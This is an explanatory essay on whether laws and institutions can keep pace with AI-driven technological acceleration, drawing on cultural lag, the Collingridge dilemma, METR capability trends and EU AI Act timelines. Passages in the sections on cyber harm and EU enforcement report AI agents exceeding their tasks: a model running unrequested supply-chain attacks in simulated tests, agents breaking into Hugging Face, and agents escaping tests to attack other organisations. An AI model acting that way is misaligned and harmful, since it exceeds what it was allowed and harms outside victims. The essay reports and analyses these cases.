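# Can institutions and human decision-making keep pace with accelerating technology?

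## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

The worry is that technology can change faster than the laws and bodies that govern it, a gap that writers on technology and government call the *pacing problem*. Laws, treaties and elections run on timetables that people set, and people think and learn at much the same speed from one generation to the next, but technology has no such fixed pace. The idea is about a century old. It has recently taken a sharper form because some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over much of the research that improves AI. They call the likely result an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in what AI systems can do, and expect a burst of other new technology to follow.

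### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the worry with a piece of imaginary history. Take everything that people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025, and fit it into the ten years after 1925. The *compression factor*, the number of times faster that events arrive, is ten. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War, atom bomb included, takes about seven months. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty newly independent states write their constitutions within a single year. The Cuban missile crisis, the thirteen-day standoff of 1962 over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle his answer to the Soviet leader's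 ultimatum. (His brother Robert, who took part, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have pushed them to a riskier course.)

None of this would matter if everything sped up together. If thought, speech, travel and meetings also ran ten times faster, Kennedy's 20 minutes would allow as much argument as the original 200 did, and history would take the same course in a tenth of the time. In a podcast interview recorded in February 2025, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill doubts that a uniform speed-up would amount to a meaningful difference.

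The amount of thought each new development gets depends on how fast deliberation moves relative to technology. If technology moves T times faster and deliberation D times faster, the thinking available for each development changes by a factor of D/T. If both speed up tenfold, each development gets as much thought as before. If technology speeds up tenfold and deliberation not at all, each gets a tenth as much; if deliberation speeds up fivefold, each gets half. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the unequal case *asymmetric acceleration* and point out that speeding up technology alone is equivalent to slowing down everything else.

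Their second thought experiment keeps the century at its full hundred years, with every invention in its usual place, but people are awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. That is a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes, so the ratio of thought to events is the same as in the compressed decade. With short waking days, however, the calendar still allows as many elections and budget rounds per invention as it really did. The compressed decade allows fewer. The United States held 25 presidential elections between 1925 and 2025, but on its fixed four-year cycle it would hold only two between 1925 and 1935. Asymmetric acceleration therefore reduces both thinking time and scheduled occasions to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the American approval of the first COVID-19 vaccine as an example of a rigid schedule. The key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the manufacturers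 announced their trial results, possibly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

The imaginary compressed century, though, conflates having less time for each decision with having more decisions to make. The missile crisis lasted thirteen days partly because the people in it spent that time arguing, drafting letters and waiting for replies. People thinking at ordinary speed would not do all of that in 31 hours merely because chips and aircraft were improving faster. Something would have to impose the shorter deadline, such as missiles that were ready sooner or a rival about to move. Otherwise, faster technology would leave people as much time for each decision but give them more of them, so a backlog would build up.

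MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such rapid progress would pose distinctive difficulties, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, and that people should prepare for them now. They do not argue that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. They expect it to bring longer healthy lives and great material abundance, among other benefits, and to bring them sooner. A reader could accept this argument and still want the technology as soon as possible.

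### Older versions of the idea

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn set out a theory of *cultural lag* in 1922. *Cultural Lag*, an encyclopedia entry by Briggle and Mitcham, summarises it as the maladjustment that follows when interdependent parts of a culture change at unequal rates. Ogburn's usual case was a change in "material culture" (machines, factories, raw materials) to which customs and laws adapted only later. He tried to measure the delay, using American forests as an example. Settlers cleared them freely, which made sense while people were few and trees were plentiful. Ogburn reckoned that a serious conservation policy should have begun around 1875, and none began before 1904, so he put the lag at a quarter of a century or more.

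The later of those two dates is on record, but the earlier one depends on a judgement about when the law *ought* to have changed, which anyone who measures a lag in this way has to make. Ogburn warned that a reform nobody has yet adopted does not prove that a lag exists. Briggle and Mitcham go further, arguing that culture sometimes changes first, as in histories that trace modern science to earlier changes in European religion and custom, and that a mismatch between two parts of a society does not mean the slower one must catch up with the faster.

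Ogburn's other main example, compensation for industrial accidents, complicates the modern argument because slow deliberation doesn't fully explain the delay. By one estimate he used, industrial accidents killed about 25,000 Americans in 1913. Under the older liability laws, an injured worker generally had to sue his employer and wait. Germany had had automatic compensation since 1884, so American legislators lacked neither the idea nor the time to consider it. Ogburn attributed part of the delay to divided interests, since workers felt the need for the change but society as a whole had to make it, and faster deliberation would have done little about that.

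Ogburn had compared one part of society with another. In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler, an American journalist, compared the pace of change with the pace at which a person can respond. His model was culture shock, the bewilderment of a traveller who no longer knows what yes means or whether a fixed price is really fixed. In future shock, people are bewildered by their own society as it changes, and they cannot return to the one they knew. Toffler predicted that millions of people would become "progressively incompetent to deal rationally with their environments", an early form of the claim that speed damages judgement as well as leaving rules out of date.

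Toffler's forecast has not aged especially well. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a retrospective by a professional futurist, concludes that people have proved more adaptive and resilient than he predicted, though it grants that there is a case for his view. Another essay titled *Future Shock* (1971), in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, holds that technology changed daily life far more drastically between 1890 and 1920 than in the thirty years before 1971, and that the stress of the late 1960s came largely from social and political change. Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, likewise attributes the upheavals of that decade to people rather than machines. If they are right, Toffler saw real distress but blamed the wrong cause, and others could easily repeat that mistake when people feel hurried.

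In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, added the problem of timing. To avoid a technology's harm, he reasoned, people must know about the harm while they can still change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes the resulting difficulty, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, that a technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known and hardest afterwards. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could have altered it easily, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the early ignorance to the fact that effects become evident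 only as people build the technology into products, deploy it and scale it up.

Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought impossible. Croy thinks foresight comes in degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could predict its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of the petrol car. That seems right, and it turns a strict dilemma into a question of how much people know at a given date. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma much more often than they examine it in depth.

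The dilemma does not depend on acceleration and would arise even for a technology that took two hundred years to spread. As in the compressed century, acceleration makes it worse only if one process speeds up more than another, in this case if adoption speeds up more than the discovery of harm. Suppose a product reaches general use in two years instead of twenty, while its harm still takes ten years to show up in human bodies. The evidence then arrives eight years after the product has become hard to withdraw, instead of ten years before. If better instruments also made the discovery of harm ten times faster, regulators would have the evidence after one year, still before the product was in general use.

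The phrase "the pacing problem" is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), an edited book on biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics and similar fields. In his own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is "if anything, slowing down", with legislatures in gridlock, regulation ossified and courts proceeding at a glacial pace. He concludes that some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others under no meaningful oversight at all. His claim that oversight is slowing is stronger than the compressed century requires, since asymmetric acceleration would occur even if legislatures kept their usual pace.

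### The argument in four premises

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with four premises.

1. Technology speeds up greatly.
2. The people and institutions that govern it do not speed up to match.
3. Having less time to decide makes decisions worse or riskier.
4. Some of those decisions are hard to reverse.

The conclusion is that rapid technological change exposes a society to serious and lasting mistakes that it would have avoided at a slower pace. Different authors make different parts of this argument. Marchant and his colleagues assert the first two premises and conclude that oversight is poor, which is a serious problem but much less serious than lasting disaster. Toffler makes a version of the claim about judgement and supports it with anecdotes. MacAskill and Moorhouse need all four premises. Their version of the first is a forecast that a century of progress will happen in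 under a decade, and one can doubt that forecast without doubting the other premises.

Each premise can also be partly true. AI might speed up government as well as research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI advisers could help a great deal, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions down. Having less time might do little harm when a decision is easy or officials have rehearsed it.

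How alarmed one should be probably depends most on whether mistakes can be reversed. If people can undo a mistake easily, a society can act fast and correct itself, much as Collingridge advised. In *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill gives the United States Constitution as an example of the opposite case. A fairly small group of men wrote it in the late eighteenth century and made it very hard to amend, and it still shapes American politics. He and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to force choices of similar weight, such as what legal status digital minds should have or who may claim resources in space. Reversibility also depends on the pace of change. A bad law that takes five years to repeal is reversible when change is slow, but it may be close to permanent when change is fast, because others will have built on it long before the repeal.

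### Late, wrong and reckless decisions

People who worry about pace tend to conflate three failures. MacAskill and Moorhouse do this when they say that hurry raises the odds of "a major fumble". The three failures have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

A decision can come too late. Ogburn's example is American forest policy, where conservation was a sound choice but would have been better a generation earlier. Outdated rules are also cases of lateness, as are the technologies for which Marchant found no oversight. This can happen even when nobody reasons badly or feels rushed, because an institution that decides well at its usual pace will still be late if the world has changed in the meantime.

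A decision can also be timely but wrong, meaning that better-informed people would have rejected it. A lawmaker regulating cars in 1908 might have acted promptly to stop them frightening horses but, out of ignorance, done nothing about exhaust fumes. Extra time helps prevent such mistakes only if it brings knowledge, and another thirty days of debate in 1908 would have brought very little.

Choosing greater risk is a different failure, and the one Robert Kennedy had in mind. A leader may fully understand the options and still take the one with the larger chance of catastrophe, because a deadline has ruled out slower, safer alternatives or because a rival may strike first. This choice need not be an error. A gamble can be the best option left when time is short, and in that case the fault lies in whatever used up the time.

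Evidence for one of these failures is poor evidence for the others. Figures on how long a parliament takes to pass a law can help show whether governments act late, but they are almost no help in judging whether ministers in a hurry become reckless. Likewise, a laboratory finding that hurried people gamble more would not show that governments act late. A remedy for one failure can also make another worse. If Congress abolished the FDA's fifteen days of public notice, vaccines might reach patients sooner, but outside scientists would have fifteen fewer days to prepare their objections.

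## Is technology speeding up enough to outrun institutions?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a tenfold acceleration of technology, based on the growth of research effort. Nobody has measured such an acceleration. The forecast would hold even if some of the numbers behind it were badly wrong, but it depends on two assumptions being roughly right.

### From research effort to a century in a decade

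MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of equally able "AI researchers" to grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year.

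They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, which is the ratio of the two yearly increases (2,400% against 4%). The gap is smaller when measured by doubling time. At these rates, AI effort doubles in about two and a half months and human effort in nearly 18 years, a ratio of about 80.

With AI research effort growing 25-fold a year, total research effort would hardly change until AI came close to parity with human researchers, and then it would rise sharply. If AI effort today were a thousandth of human effort, it would reach 2.5% of the human total after one year, about 60% after two, and more than 15 times that total after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and quite possible within one.

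More research does not bring proportionally more technology, however, because researchers use up the easier ideas first, and people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would need to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time.

A rough calculation shows why the number is so much larger than ten. Suppose research effort must grow 4% a year to keep technology advancing at a steady pace. Over a century, effort would grow about 50-fold just to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If the same progress were compressed into a decade, ideas would be just as hard to find by the end of it. Maintaining the old pace would then take 50 times today's effort, and going ten times faster would take 500 times, or more once duplicated work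 is counted.

In their conservative scenario, AI reaches parity only once training runs have stopped getting bigger, and AI does not feed back into faster improvement of its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which in their model is enough for more than three hundred years of progress. Physical experiments, laboratory equipment and human drug trials would hold research back, so they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. (Their text puts growth in the conservative case at ten billion-fold, but their table has ten million, which is what fivefold growth for ten years comes to. Even that exceeds the requirement a thousand times over.)

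A 10,000-fold increase in ten years requires growth of only 2.5 times a year, a tenth of the starting estimate of 25, so the argument doesn't depend much on whether 25 is right. It depends heavily on AI matching humans at nearly all the thinking that research involves, and on a factor of ten being enough to account for whatever more thinking can't speed up. A million extra researchers can design a better drug trial, but if the trial has to follow patients for five years, they still have to wait for it.

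MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century of progress in a decade even if medicine stood still. That may be true of human knowledge as a whole, but it makes the worry about institutions less pressing, because a century of pure mathematics in ten years would demand far less of a parliament than a century of medicine.

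### What the newer measurements add

Both factors behind the 25 were estimates from early 2025. The tenfold fall in cost came largely from price lists. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), collects newer estimates. Prices for a fixed level of performance have been falling by a factor of five to 13 a year, partly because sellers compete, while the underlying computing cost has been falling by a factor of four or more. Spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying that by a fall in cost of between four and 13 times gives growth in AI effort of between ten and 33 times a year. That range includes 25, and its low end is still well above 2.5.

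The other input from 2025 was how fast the models improve, which MacAskill and Moorhouse based on a finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months, compared with 165 days on its old set.

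METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual horizons were much less stable, since a consistent error in those times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that length.

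Some doublings of the AI time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was much easier for the models than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If he is right, recent doublings represent more improvement than some earlier ones.

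Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both the 50% and the 80% horizons from METR's data. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, had horizons of 4.9 hours and 49 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by less than half, but the margins of error are wide enough that this difference in growth could be chance.

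Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best models have gained 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, in line with METR's own trend. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen somewhat faster, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

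A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI ability has equal units like a thermometer's. A gain of ten points at the top of a scale need not be as large as a gain of ten at the bottom, so nobody can strictly say that AI is improving at a constant or a rising rate. That seems right, and it means that the shape of the line on Epoch's index is poor evidence for or against acceleration. For institutions, what AI systems can do in practice is a better guide than the slope of any index.

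### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The intelligence explosion depends on AI doing the work that improves AI, and by late 2026 there was some direct evidence on whether it does. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. But according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate in that card was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, rising to about 1.7 in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5.

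METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. In November they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the measurement behind the estimate. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

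The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is less than double.

Even that number is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the judgement on trust. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

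Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's gain to catching up after starting behind. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but laboratories also spend money on other inputs.

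Staff estimates are less reliable than such measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

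OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at real research jobs inside the company. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Part of the rise in success may have come from staff changing which jobs they handed over as the agents improved.

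In October, OpenAI's agents were failing slightly more than half of all jobs of two to four hours, months after METR had put a model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. At 80% reliability, Naam finds horizons of about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long. Some of the difference comes from how task length is measured, since METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist may do the same job up to ten times faster. The rest probably comes from real work being messier than tasks that a computer can mark.

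METR's own newer tests support that explanation. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models kept improving exponentially on some measures but did worse on work that required judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's researchers considered useful.

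Doubling the pace of progress at a leading laboratory is a much smaller change than a whole civilisation making a century of progress in ten years. But the derivation predicts little visible effect before parity, so today's modest speed-up doesn't refute it. The poor results on judgement are more relevant to the argument, because parity requires AI to do nearly all of a researcher's thinking, including choosing what to investigate.

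### Diffusion as a brake

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter a great deal, as electricity and the internet did, but they deny that the speed of invention sets the speed of social change. After researchers find a new method, firms must turn it into products, people must adopt them, and organisations must rearrange their work around them. The spread of a technology into ordinary use, called *diffusion*, is therefore limited by how quickly people and organisations change.

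Electric power is their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came only after they had put a motor at each machine and redesigned the whole factory to follow the flow of work, which took decades.

New tools spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical software company Epic sold to American hospitals. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it on hospital patients. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and they would still need to test a more capable model in their own wards. An organisation can learn much of what it needs to know about a tool only by using it, on a scale small enough that mistakes do little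 harm.

They also distrust benchmarks, and METR's recent tests broadly support their reasoning. A model can pass the bar exam and still be a poor lawyer, because examiners choose questions that are easy to mark. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's turn to open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the weak results. They also warn against counting everyone who has tried AI as dependent on it. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

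If they are right, technology can advance quickly in the laboratory and still reach most of the places where laws apply at a pace lawmakers are used to. A labour ministry, for example, would have to keep up with how quickly employers adopt AI rather than how quickly OpenAI develops it.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, which gives a partial test. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports the results. The share of firms answering yes to the same question rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. Over those eight months, METR's trend implies that the length of tasks AI could complete nearly quadrupled. If the share of firms using AI kept rising by half a point a month, it would not reach half until early 2031.

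A yes-or-no question doesn't measure how heavily firms use AI, though. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Four more firms in every hundred can't account for that growth, so existing customers must be buying far more. OpenAI's own researchers are an extreme case. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of its agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth.

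The Census figures therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor on how widely AI is spreading, but they don't show that its effects will stay small while it spreads, because a minority of firms may change very fast while most barely change. There is also reason to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did, since firms can get it through computers they already own, and a system able to do a whole job might need less reorganisation around it. The data so far show no jump in the number of adopters.

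### Where harm does not wait for diffusion

Slow adoption delays a technology's effects only where the technology has to be widely adopted before it changes anything. In cyber attacks, one capable AI system and a network connection can be enough, because the victims already use computers and can be attacked whether or not they have adopted AI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. In September it published results from a simulated test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026), the model completed an attack through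 software that its targets relied on in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. These rates come from simulations with unprotected models, so they don't measure the chance of a real attack.

But a real one had already occurred that July. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. The attack did not depend on customers adopting anything.

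Slow diffusion can make matters worse, because defences must spread before they can protect people. Genewein and colleagues mention work in which OpenAI's systems found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted repairs for them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such tools to favour defenders, who can search their own software before anyone attacks it. That is plausible for a large company with a security team, but a repair protects a hospital or a water utility only after someone there installs it, and an attacker can use the flaw as soon as he knows of it.

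### Which pace institutions have to match

For most of the economy, what matters is how fast technology is adopted. Rules on AI in hiring, teaching or medical diagnosis have to keep up with its use by employers, schools and hospitals. The Census figures suggest that lawmakers have years rather than months to write those rules, though less time in the industries that adopt AI first. New medicines will arrive no faster than companies can run trials, even if AI multiplies the number of candidates. The strain on drug regulators would come from a longer queue, as it would in the compressed century for decisions that events don't force to be made sooner.

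In cyber security, the bodies that set defences have to update them as often as new generations of AI models appear, which is now every few months. Those who respond to attacks have only days or hours. A law that takes two years to pass can assign responsibilities and fund responders in advance, but it is too slow to deal with a particular attack.

AI development depends least on diffusion, because the inventors are also the first users. Current oversight already struggles to keep pace with the handful of laboratories involved. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. By the time METR published that judgement on 5 November,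 Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to The Indian Express.

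## How slow are laws and regulators, and why?

A major law or regulation usually takes years to write, and officials may need years more before they can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, took three years and three months from proposal to entry into force, and parts of it will not apply until 2028. Important federal rules in the United States often take about as long. But some of the delay protects people from bad rules, and some gaps between law and technology would remain even if parliaments worked ten times faster.

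### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, banning a few practices and setting strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, while the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, were still negotiating. They added a chapter on such models and reached a deal in December 2023. Most of the later dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates, and the dates for the bans come from the European Commission's *AI Act*.

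| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | 31 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | First eight bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
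| December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images applies | 67 |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems inside regulated products apply | 87 |

The size of the lag depends on the start and end dates chosen, as Ogburn also found with American forests. The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release and became enforceable after 44 months. METR's trend implies that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about ten times over those 44 months.

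The duties on general-purpose models came 28 months before the first of the high-risk duties, even though the high-risk duties were in the draft from the beginning. This suggests that fast-moving technology was not the main cause of delay, because the general-purpose duties would then probably have come last.

The high-risk duties are late mainly because companies have no detailed instructions for meeting them. The Act describes these duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply. In May 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had come out.

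The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that standards and guidelines had to be in place first and that the EU was not backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article mentions that large technology firms had lobbied for looser rules, so the missing standards may not be the whole explanation. But the standards were missing, and this part of the Act came too early for the bodies that had to carry it out. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) also attributes the delay to rules that preceded the guidance companies needed to follow them.

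The AI part of the Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, roughly a fifth as long as the AI Act took. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged and gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties.

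The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps and similar systems from 2 December. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general image tool that could foreseeably produce such pictures is legal only if its maker has adequate safeguards. Companies need to know what counts as adequate, but the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies must therefore obey the ban for at least five weeks before they can read the final version.

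The EU began enforcing its duties on general-purpose models fairly promptly. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported in early December, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.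 The Commission had still not announced a formal case nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

### American rules and the ossification debate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) that 16 federal rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO found that standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. Neither average describes a typical federal rule, because GAO picked the 16 rules as case studies and courts hold OSHA to an unusually strict standard of evidence.

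Since the early 1990s many American legal scholars have argued that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning it has become so slow and costly that agencies avoid it. Thomas McGarity gave the best-known version in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). Judges had begun to examine agencies' reasoning more closely, and presidents and Congress had required more analysis of costs and other effects. An agency that expects a lawsuit will spend years building a record to defend its rule, or issue informal guidance instead. Marchant's description of regulation as ossified echoes this literature.

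Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used large sets of federal rules to test whether procedural requirements slow rulemaking, a problem known as ossification. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they found that agencies still issued many rules, and fairly quickly, despite these requirements. Some requirements were even associated with faster completion, though this association weakened or reversed as requirements accumulated. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990 and found mixed and fairly weak evidence that ossification was serious or widespread.

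Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most rules are minor, and that the ossification theory concerns the few that are important and contested. This is a good objection, because an agency can issue hundreds of routine rules on fishing seasons or aircraft parts and still take a decade to regulate one dangerous chemical. Counts of finished rules also leave out rules that agencies never started because they expected to lose in court.

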